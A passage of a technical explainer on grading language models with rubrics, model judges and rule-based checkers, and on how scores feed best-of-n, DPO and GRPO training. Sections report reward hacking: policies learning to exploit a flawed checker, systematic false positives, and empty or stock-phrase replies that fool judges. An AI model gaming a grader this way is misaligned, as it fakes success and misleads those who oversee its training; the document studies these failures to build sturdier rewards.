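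A model can grade an answer with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, descriptions of several performance levels, or free-text criticism. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and free-text criticism as expressive but hard to turn into a number. Descriptions of performance levels lie somewhere between the two.

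### Running HealthBench

HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to write more than 48,000 criteria for them. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* documents a version for Inspect. In its worked example, a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes has to start insulin and is afraid of needles. Her rubric gives 7 points for safety monitoring instructions and 6 for addressing her fear, and takes away 8 for fabricated clinical information. The harness, the software that runs the evaluation, goes through these steps:

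1. Send the conversation to the model under test and collect its reply.
2. Send the judge the conversation and reply with a single criterion, and ask for a structured verdict. Repeat for every criterion, which usually takes 10 to 20 calls per conversation.
3. Add up the points and divide by the total positive weight. The example reply meets all four positive criteria and avoids both negative ones, so it scores 22/22.
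4. Average the scores over all conversations and limit the result to between 0 and 1.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by drawing 1,000 random samples from the scores, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much their averages vary.

One pass over the full benchmark therefore takes more than 48,000 judge calls. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results the same way, with a separate request for each of 41,180 criteria. Sending the whole rubric at once is cheaper. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tried both methods with three language-model judges on HealthBench and on a set of chemistry answers. Accuracy changed by −0.9 to +2.2 points, which counts as parity in the paper's analysis, so single-criterion calls may not be worth their cost.

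The uncertainty estimate in step 5 accounts for the choice of conversations but not for the judge's errors, so a judge that is always too lenient can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. Scores from different judges are also not safely comparable. Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as its default judge, while HealthBench's own grader was the larger GPT-4.1. On the full benchmark, the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.22 with the small judge and 0.16 in OpenAI's results. The much stronger o3 scored 0.505 on 250 conversations with the small judge and 0.60 in OpenAI's results. Differences in samples and model settings may explain part of this, but the pattern suggests that the weaker judge brings the scores of good and bad models closer together.

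The rubric can also be wrong, even if the judge applies it perfectly. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, where the emergency numbers, drugs and clinical guidelines differ. In one case about cough syrup, a rubric with only the drug's name changed would have penalised an accurate statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. The study then graded 18 models with both the adapted rubrics and plain translations. The two rankings were similar (Kendall's τ of 0.817), but verdicts flipped on 17.7% of the criteria that the adaptation had changed, compared with 7.3% from regrading alone. Translated rubrics might therefore be adequate for ranking models but still give a policy the wrong correction on individual answers.

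### Training a judge, and letting it reason

Developers can prompt a general-purpose model to act as a judge or train one for the job. Training starts from questions and answers with known verdicts. Singh and colleagues describe three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a stronger model writes judgements, and the new judge learns to imitate those that reach the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the judgements that reach the wrong verdict, and trains the judge to prefer the correct ones. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own judgements and receives a reward when the verdict is right, so it needs no examples to imitate.

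Liu and colleagues combined two of these methods. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, score about 164,000 answers, and trained smaller Qwen3 models from Alibaba to imitate its reasoning and scores. Then they applied GRPO with a reward of 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where ŝ is the small judge's score, s is the large model's score and 81 is the largest possible squared error. A score that is off by three receives about 0.89, while an invalid output receives −1. Malformed outputs fell from 5–10% to under 1%, and this better formatting accounted for most of the second stage's benefit.

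A trained judge can become less accurate when it grades answers from newer models. Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers to olympiad-style maths problems from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and tested the judges on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Consistent accuracy fell in all nine combinations of judge model and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on newer answers improved accuracy on them in every combination, by up to 7.6 points, so part of the loss came from outdated training data. The newer answers may also be harder to judge. The judges also did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training.

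Evidence is mixed on whether judges grade better when they reason before giving a verdict. Before any judge training, the Qwen3 models generally agreed better with gpt-oss-120b when they reasoned first, except for the smallest, which often skipped the reasoning even when it was switched on. After training, the difference became much smaller. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that when the score was the mean of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, an immediate verdict worked better than reasoning first in 30 of 40 comparisons. One plausible explanation is that after reasoning its way to a 7, a judge puts nearly all its probability on 7, so the mean no longer reflects its uncertainty.

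Reasoning should help most when a verdict depends on working something out. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges to write and run code while they reason, so they can check a calculation instead of estimating whether it is right.

### How good is a judge?

The simplest measure of a judge is raw agreement, the share of its verdicts that match a person's. It can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. HealthBench includes 60,896 physician grades for testing judges, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 77% of them are "met". A program that always answered "met" would reach 77% agreement.

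Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the program that always answers "met", pₒ and pₑ are both 0.77, so κ is 0.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse which of two groups of graders appears more consistent. Pairs of HealthBench physicians agree about 78% of the time. If each marks 77% of criteria as met, chance agreement is 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.646, which gives a κ of roughly 0.38. The physicians who graded replies for Hisada and colleagues agreed slightly less often, 75.6% of the time, but their κ was higher, at 0.51. Their verdicts were more evenly split, so chance agreement was only about 50%.

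HealthBench uses macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting "met" verdicts and one for detecting "not met" verdicts. The program that always answers "met" scores 0.87 on the first and 0 on the second, so its macro-F1 is about 0.44. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also uses macro-F1 because it is less sensitive than raw agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other.

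For numerical scores, the size of a disagreement also matters. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For evenly spaced scores, alpha squares each difference, so a disagreement between 2 and 9 counts 49 times as much as one between 8 and 9. Liu and colleagues used alpha for their scores from 0 to 9.

Measures of agreement between a model and human graders have no natural pass mark, because human graders also disagree with each other. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against them, about as well as they agree with one another. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used this kind of comparison to decide whether a judge model was acceptable. Three senior physicians graded 159 items, and their majority vote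 became the correct verdict. The judge was acceptable if its macro-F1 was no lower than the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second condition makes a mediocre judge easier to accept when the test is smaller, because the interval is wider.

Some human disagreement is avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer prompts could therefore increase agreement a little, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in grades, and most of the variation was specific to the case.

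Results from 2026 depend heavily on the task and on who supplies the correct verdicts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three judges were right on about 70% to 80% of HealthBench verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose members reached macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3 (out of 100) against human graders on medical and science rubrics. They then compared cheaper judges with the panel's majority vote. The medical results, as percentages of all verdicts, were:

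| Judge | Agreement | Wrongly marked met | Wrongly marked not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 1.0 |

The two error rates add up to the total disagreement, so each is a share of all criteria, not just the unmet ones. If half the criteria were unmet, GPT-4o-mini would wrongly accept about 21% of those. Agreement with a panel of models may also overstate agreement with people, because models can make the same mistakes.

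A good result for a judge means different things on different benchmarks. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) evaluates 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, in which experts chose the answer they preferred, and 350 items from JudgeBench, which have objectively correct verdicts. A judge that favors the style people like could do well on MT-Bench and still miss errors in mathematics.

### Why agreement does not make a judge a good reward

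Because training favours whatever the judge accepts, a small error rate can do a lot of damage on difficult prompts. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, and the policy writes eight answers to such a prompt, all of them bad. The judge accepts at least one of them about 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). In those groups, only wrong answers earn an above-average reward, so training reinforces mistakes.

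Overall agreement also combines false positives and false negatives, which affect training differently. False positives show what training would reward too much, and false negatives show what it would reward too little. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) therefore reports the two rates separately for eight judges, tested on whether cited sources are relevant and support the claims made. In the medical table above, Qwen3-30B-A3B almost never rejects anything that the panel accepts, but if it were used as a reward, it would give credit for a lot of missing content.

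A judge can also reach high agreement by recognising which criteria nearly every reply meets. That doesn't help GRPO, which needs the judge to separate replies of similar quality to the same prompt. HealthBench's physicians also disagreed most about borderline replies.

The training experiments support this. Liu and colleagues found that their judges' agreement on the fixed test did not accurately reflect their usefulness for training a policy. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, which had 92% agreement, to train a policy on medical questions. All three panel members rejected 15% to 21% of the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit.

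## Should answers with a known solution be checked by rules or by a model?

A judge that agrees closely with people can still be unsafe to train on, so developers often prefer questions that leave the grader little to decide. Mathematics and science have many such questions, each with a reference answer that the policy's final answer must match. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains on these questions, usually with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Either hand-written rules or a judge can check for a match, and the two tend to make different mistakes.

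### How rules compare two answers

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a rule-based checker as a program that extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. Extraction is easy if the policy puts its final answer in a box, which the program can search for. The test can compare strings, allow a small numerical error, or use computer algebra. If the reference is 1/3 and the policy writes 0.333, a string comparison fails but a tolerance of 0.001 accepts the answer. If the reference is (x + 1)² and the policy writes x² + 2x + 1, an algebra program can subtract one from the other, get zero and accept the answer.

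The rules only cover equivalences that somebody thought of. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle. A program that drops the degree sign would compare 1.57 with 90 and reject the answer. Similarly, a program that compares text would reject "180 minutes" when the correct answer is "3 hours". If it stripped the units first, it would still reject "180 minutes" and would also accept "3 minutes".

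To measure how often rules fail, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label the answers. GPT-4o's labels closely matched those of two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93). They then ran three widely used rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong reasoning model. About 99% or more of the answers each checker accepted were correct. The table shows recall, the percentage of correct answers that each checker accepted. The last column shows results from a separate test on WebInstruct-Verified, a collection that includes physics and finance.

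| Checker | Math | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mainly string matching) | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Math-Verify (Hugging Face) | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

The average recall of 86% that Huang and colleagues report fits only the VERL checker on the four mathematics collections. The other two checkers average 92% to 93%, so much of the problem in ordinary mathematics comes from using a crude checker. Outside mathematics, even the better checkers reject about half of the correct answers. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated to write down.

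Graduate-level answers are even harder to check, because they are often whole expressions. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built the Principia collection of problems, whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They found that computer algebra could fail to match −4ni with −4in when the two answers also used different typesetting for the imaginary unit i. It also failed to match two infinite products that differed only in whether the index was called n or m.

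### How much better a judge does

A model judge can convert degrees to radians in its reasoning without a rule for it. Huang and colleagues tested several judges on the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model accepted 59% of the correct answers, and 79% of the answers it accepted were right. General-verifier, a smaller model trained for this task, accepted 86% of the correct answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were right.

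Aggarwal and colleagues compared Math-Verify with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on a sample of 200 answers where the two disagreed, half accepted only by Math-Verify and half only by o3. Two people judged each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both people agreed. Math-Verify was right on 10 of these (5.95%) and o3 on the other 158 (94.05%). The researchers report results for nine of the 13 model-based checkers they mention. GPT-OSS-120B did best, matching the human verdict in 95.24% of cases, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B reached 92.26%. General-verifier had the second-lowest agreement of the nine, at 82.74%.

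The sample excludes every answer on which Math-Verify agreed with o3, so the 5.95% doesn't measure Math-Verify's general accuracy. The sample does show that rules can produce false positives, since Math-Verify's precision and recall imply that it accepted 93 of the 168 answers and that 88 of those were wrong. The near-perfect precision that Huang and colleagues measured on simpler answers may therefore not carry over to complex expressions, though this sample can't show how often such errors occur.

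### What happens when each one trains a model

Huang and colleagues used the checkers to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. One version used Math-Verify alone. In the others, a model checked the answers that Math-Verify rejected. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1, this is an average over six mathematics benchmarks. For WebInstruct-Verified, it is the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

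| Training problems | Before training | Math-Verify alone | With general-verifier | With the researchers' own checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

Adding general-verifier helped every time, and it helped most on WebInstruct-Verified, where Math-Verify rejects the most correct answers. The last column shows that a checker can become more accurate on a fixed test but less useful as a reward. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to check answers, which raised its recall on the rejected answers from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. Before fine-tuning, the same model had brought the DeepScaleR score to 57.3, the best result on that collection. The policy trained with the fine-tuned checker eventually learned to exploit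 it, and on two of the three collections it finished below the policy trained with rules alone.

Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three checkers, each used separately, on DeepScaleR (mostly numerical and other simple answers) and on their Principia problems. The table shows average scores for the two multiple-choice and the two numerical benchmarks.

| Training problems | Checker | Complex expressions | Multiple choice | Numerical |
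|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.3 | 19.3 | 11.4 |
| DeepScaleR | Math-Verify | 24.1 | 44.0 | 22.4 |
| DeepScaleR | General-verifier | 25.8 | 44.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepScaleR | GPT-OSS-120B | 27.4 | 45.7 | 23.2 |
| Principia | Math-Verify | 14.9 | 30.7 | 4.7 |
| Principia | General-verifier | 8.3 | 20.7 | 0.8 |
| Principia | GPT-OSS-120B | 29.7 | 44.5 | 23.3 |

The choice of checker made little difference on DeepScaleR. On Principia, only GPT-OSS-120B worked, and training with either of the other two checkers left the model worse at numerical problems than before. GPT-OSS-120B had some advantages in this comparison because it also produced the Principia reference answers and came from the same company as o3, which graded the complex expressions. It produced the reference answers by solving each problem eight times and keeping answers that at least five attempts agreed on. Similarities between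 the checker, the reference answers and the grader could have inflated the scores on complex expressions. They are a less likely explanation for the gap on multiple-choice and numerical questions, where checking an answer is simple.

### When grading errors are random

A simple model predicts that moderate error rates should only slow learning. Let FNR be the probability that the checker rejects a correct answer and FPR the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose these depend on nothing except whether the answer is correct. The expected rewards are then:

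- for a correct answer, (1 − FNR) × 1 + FNR × 0 = 1 − FNR
- for a wrong answer, FPR × 1 + (1 − FPR) × 0 = FPR

The difference is J = 1 − FNR − FPR, known as Youden's index. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0.

A checker with a false negative rate of 0.14, roughly that of the VERL checker, and an assumed false positive rate of 0.02 gives correct answers an average reward of 0.86 and wrong ones 0.02. If the policy is right half the time, its average reward is 0.44, so correct answers score 0.42 above the average and wrong ones 0.42 below. With a perfect checker, both differences would be 0.5. The imperfect checker therefore makes the update about 16% weaker but doesn't change its direction.

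This holds even when most of the accepted answers are wrong. On a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, the checker accepts a correct answer in 0.86% of attempts and a wrong one in 1.98%, so about 70% of the rewards go to wrong answers. But those rewards are spread at random over many different mistakes, so each time a particular mistake appears it earns at most 0.02 on average, compared with 0.86 for the correct answer.

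*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same gap and tries to correct for it. One correction is to replace each reward r with (r − FPR)/J. In the example, a rejection becomes −0.024 and an acceptance 1.167, which makes the expected rewards exactly 0 and 1 again. The usual form of GRPO cancels this correction when it normalises rewards within each group, so Cai and colleagues had to leave out the normalisation.

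Their other correction needs only the FNR. It multiplies the update for each accepted answer by FNR and the update for each rejected answer by FNR − 1, here 0.14 and −0.86. The average multiplier for a correct answer is then 0.86 × 0.14 − 0.14 × 0.86 = 0. For a wrong answer, it is 0.02 × 0.14 − 0.98 × 0.86 = −0.84. The policy moves towards correct answers because the updates make wrong ones less likely.

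Other work mostly supports the simple model when errors are random or spread out. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that noise mostly slows training when J is above 0, but that training stagnates or makes the policy worse when J is 0 or below, even with more computing power. It also finds that false positives often do more damage than false negatives at the same J. The formula does not predict this difference because it treats both errors alike. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming problems whose weak tests let some faulty programs pass. J was well above 0, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common during training. But nearly half of the undeserved reward in one run went to programs with real bugs, and it was concentrated on particular tasks, so an average across tasks would not show the problem.

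### When errors depend on the form of the answer

Real checkers do not reject correct answers at random. Suppose that 14% of correct answers are in degrees, and that the checker rejects all of these but accepts every correct answer in radians. The false negative rate is still 0.14, but the policy can raise its reward by switching to radians. This switch is harmless if the policy can use either unit. But if the correct answer is a long expression that the checker never accepts, the policy gets no reward for solving the problem.

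Systematic false positives are more dangerous. Suppose that 2% of wrong answers share a feature that makes the checker always accept them, while it rejects correct answers at random 14% of the time. The overall rates and J are the same as before, but a wrong answer with that feature gets a reward of 1, while a correct answer gets 0.86 on average. The policy's best strategy is now to give wrong answers with that feature, and as it learns to do so, the FPR climbs from 0.02 towards 1. *Checking the Checkers* makes the same distinction between systematic errors, which training can teach a policy to exploit or avoid, and random errors, which have no pattern for it to learn.

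Cai and colleagues simulated a checker whose errors depend on the answer's format. It accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in riskier ones, such as decimals. J is 0.75 for the ordinary formats and 0.35 for the others, so the simple model predicts slower progress, but the policy's average score over six benchmarks fell from 20.3 before training to 17.6 after it. With the two corrections, the average rose to 31.2 and 31.9. These results are surprisingly good because the correction formulas assume constant error rates, though part of the gain may come from leaving out GRPO's usual normalisation.

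In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), systematic checker errors on a fairly simple task delayed learning, stopped it early or made it collapse, depending on the pattern of errors. Neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicted which outcome occurred. The researchers specified the error patterns by hand, so real checkers may behave differently. Still, the results for general-verifier fit the finding. It was right on most of the 168 Principia cases, yet a policy trained on its verdicts ended up worse than before training. Developers therefore need to know which answers a checker gets wrong, which they can't learn from a single accuracy figure.

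### Judges that accept an answer with nothing in it

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an especially bad systematic error. Judges given a question and its reference answer accepted replies with no content, such as stray punctuation or a stock phrase that announces a solution without giving one. Averaged over ten such replies and five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Ordinary tests did not reveal this error, since Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human verdicts on real answers with a kappa of 0.88.

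One possible explanation is that the judge starts solving the question itself, reaches the reference answer and overlooks the reply. If so, removing the question from the prompt should help. It did in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0 on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder problems. On two sets of more general questions, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other. A judge also often needs to see such questions to interpret the answers. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the overall rate for the 72-billion-parameter model to 50.9% but raised it for the seven-billion-parameter version from 12.6% to 40.4%.

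Zhao and colleagues propose training the judge on empty answers. They generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually says nothing of substance, and labelled them all as wrong. They then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. The model accepted 0.1% of empty replies that it had not seen in training, and its agreement with human judgments, measured by kappa, was 0.90. An earlier model trained on the 160,000 examples alone accepted only 1.1% on average, so the ordinary examples may account for much of the improvement. The extra data made more difference in the worst case, where acceptance fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. This training covers one known kind of false positive, and Zhao and colleagues leave misleading phrases at the end of an answer to future work.

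### Rules first, then a judge

Huang and colleagues used a hybrid that sends an answer to the judge only if the rules reject it. This saves computation, though adding a small judge still lengthened training by 25.7%. It also keeps the judge from wrongly rejecting correct answers in standard form. On Skywork-OR1, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge alone accepted 72% of correct answers, Math-Verify alone accepted 88%, and the two together accepted 90%.

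A hybrid can only add to the answers the rules accept, so it never removes a false positive. Suppose that, of the answers rejected by the rules in the earlier example, the judge accepts 60% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones.

| | FNR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Rules, then judge | 0.14 × 0.4 = 0.056 | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069 | 0.875 |

J improves slightly, but false positives more than triple. The new ones come from the judge, whose errors may follow a pattern that the policy can learn. The rules don't prevent empty answers from being accepted either, because they reject them and then pass them to the judge.

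Cai and colleagues got worse results from a similar hybrid. They also trained on DeepScaleR, with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge called TinyV. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. For the last column, they used TinyV's verdicts to estimate the FNR for their second correction.

| Policy | Before training | Rules | Judge | Rules, then judge | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
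| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Rules beat the judge for all four policies and beat the uncorrected hybrid for three. Much of the conflict with Huang and colleagues' results is probably due to the different judges. Their gains of about two points on mathematics also come from comparing the best checkpoint of each run. The last column suggests that a judge too unreliable to provide rewards may still be good enough to estimate how often the rules are wrong.

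Some types of judge are also harder to fool than others. Huang and colleagues tested 16 models with empty, garbled or manipulative answers. Two versions of xVerify, a checker that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, were the hardest to fool. The larger version accepted at most 1.1% of any of the six main kinds of attack, while general-verifier accepted up to 28.5%. When the larger xVerify was the judge in a hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's held-out verdicts throughout training. The model trained this way scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 15.3% for rules alone.

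The evidence therefore supports using a good rule-based checker for numerical and other short answers, and adding a robust judge if the rules reject too many correct answers. Complex expressions need a strong judge from the start. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on the Principia problems where both Math-Verify and a small fine-tuned checker failed, but Aggarwal and colleagues did not report how it handles empty answers.

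## How does a score change a model's behaviour?

Developers can use a score from a rule, a metric or a judge in the same few ways. They can sample several answers and keep the best, use the scores to pair better answers with worse ones for training, or use each score as a reward in reinforcement learning. These methods differ in how far they can move the model from its starting behaviour, and so in how much harm a grading error can do.

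### Keeping the best of several answers

Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, doesn't change the model's weights, so it works on a model that developers can't retrain. But they have to generate and grade n answers every time somebody asks a question.

Suppose a policy solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of eight attempts is right is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, and a perfect grader would find it. The checker from the earlier example rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. If it picks at random among the answers it accepts, it returns a correct one about 75% of the time. More samples can raise this only to about 91%, because 9% of the answers it accepts are wrong. On a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, the limit is about 30%. Random errors like these mostly just slow training, but when the checker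 is used to select an answer, they can give the user a wrong one.

Selection also can't return an answer that the model doesn't write. If an answer turns up once in a thousand samples, best-of-ten can return it at most about 1% of the time. This cap, which training removes, limits both the possible improvement and the damage from a flawed grader, since a strange answer that the grader overrates stays rare.

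The selected answers can also become training data. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers to each of about 3,000 factual questions, reasoning before each one. They graded the answers with VeriScore, which checks claims as FActScore does but against web search results. They then fine-tuned the model on the answer to each question that had the highest share of supported claims. On six benchmarks, that share rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5, so some of the gain came from saying less.

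### Training on pairs of answers

Each time a judge picks the better of two answers, it produces a preference pair, and developers can train a reward model on a collection of such pairs. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of A beating B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, it predicts that the judge will pick A 73% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the judge picked. This loss is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B, so a wrong prediction causes a larger correction.

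The first reward models for language learned from human comparisons of answers. In 2022 Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced much of this human labelling with a written list of principles. A model criticised its own answers in light of a principle and revised them, and the developers fine-tuned it on the revisions. A model then picked which of two answers better fitted a principle. The developers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Shan and Shao credit this work with pioneering the use of explicit principles to guide AI feedback. Researchers call the general approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Comparisons made by a model cost less than human ones, but the reward model also learns that model's mistakes.

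Direct preference optimisation (DPO), already mentioned as a way to train judges, uses the pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, it minimises:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)] − β log [π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r)] )

Here π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets how strongly the method resists change. At the start, π and π_ref are equal and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so it also falls when both answers become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

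The choice of pairs affects what the policy learns. From ten answers to each question, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues took the two that differed most in their share of supported claims. They required a gap of more than ten percentage points and lengths within about 10% of each other. Without the length condition, the more factual answer would usually be the shorter one, and DPO would train the policy to write short answers. After fine-tuning and DPO, 67.8% of the model's claims were supported, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

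DPO usually trains on answers collected once, before training. As the policy changes, its own answers become less like those, and the preference pairs may no longer cover its current mistakes. Reinforcement learning uses fresh answers, graded throughout training, and it now dominates in research on rubrics. Of 19 methods that Shan and Shao compare, nine use GRPO or an extension, four use the older PPO or an extension, three use DPO or an extension, and three only train a reward model.

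### How GRPO turns scores into updates

GRPO gives each answer in a group an advantage, which measures how far its score is above or below the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a judge gives four answers the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.218.

| Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
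|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.25 | −1.15 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 1.61 |

The update raises the probability of every word in the last answer and lowers it for the words in the other three, most of all in the first. The two middle answers become slightly less likely even if they are good, because another answer to the same prompt scored higher. PPO estimates the average score with a second network, typically as large as the policy. GRPO saves a lot of memory by computing the average from the group's scores instead.

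A judge that adds 0.1 to every score doesn't change the advantages, because the mean rises by the same amount. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, so scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.08 would give the same advantages as those in the table. A judge whose scores barely differ therefore causes as strong an update as one whose scores differ widely. With scores of 0 and 1, the division gives rare successes larger advantages. If four of eight answers pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of 1, but if only one passes, it gets 2.65. This helps the policy learn from a lucky solution to a hard problem, but it gives a lone false positive the same boost. Some versions of GRPO, including the one that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used, leave out the division.

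GRPO also limits how much a single batch of answers can change the policy. It compares each word's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio between them moves too far from 1. With a limit of 20%, if a word had a probability of 10%, GRPO stops rewarding increases beyond 12%. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so small changes can still add up to a large one.

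### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

To restrain this longer drift, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, write the objective in its standard form:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers the policy generates, and it is zero when the policy matches the starting model. Suppose an answer's probability rises from 0.01 in the starting model to 0.5 in the policy. The log ratio is then about 3.9, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.39 each time the policy generates that answer. The change is worthwhile only if the answer's extra reward makes up for the penalty.

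The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Training thus multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Take two answers that start out equally likely, one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0. With β at 1, the better-scored answer ends up 2.7 times as likely, and with β at 0.1 it ends up about 22,000 times as likely. If it had started a million times less likely than its rival, it would remain the rarer of the two even with β at 0.1. This is how the penalty holds back gibberish that a grader happens to like. It holds back an unusual but excellent answer just as strongly, because it depends only on the starting model's probabilities. (DPO's loss comes from the same formula. Solving it for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for both answers and cancels out.)

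In practice the penalty can be very weak. Chen, Asai and colleagues set β at 0.001 for their larger model. At that setting the formula would permit almost any change, though it applies only roughly because GRPO rescales rewards. They also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, and this rule may have prevented some of the losses that the penalty is usually credited with preventing.

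### Rewards for supported facts

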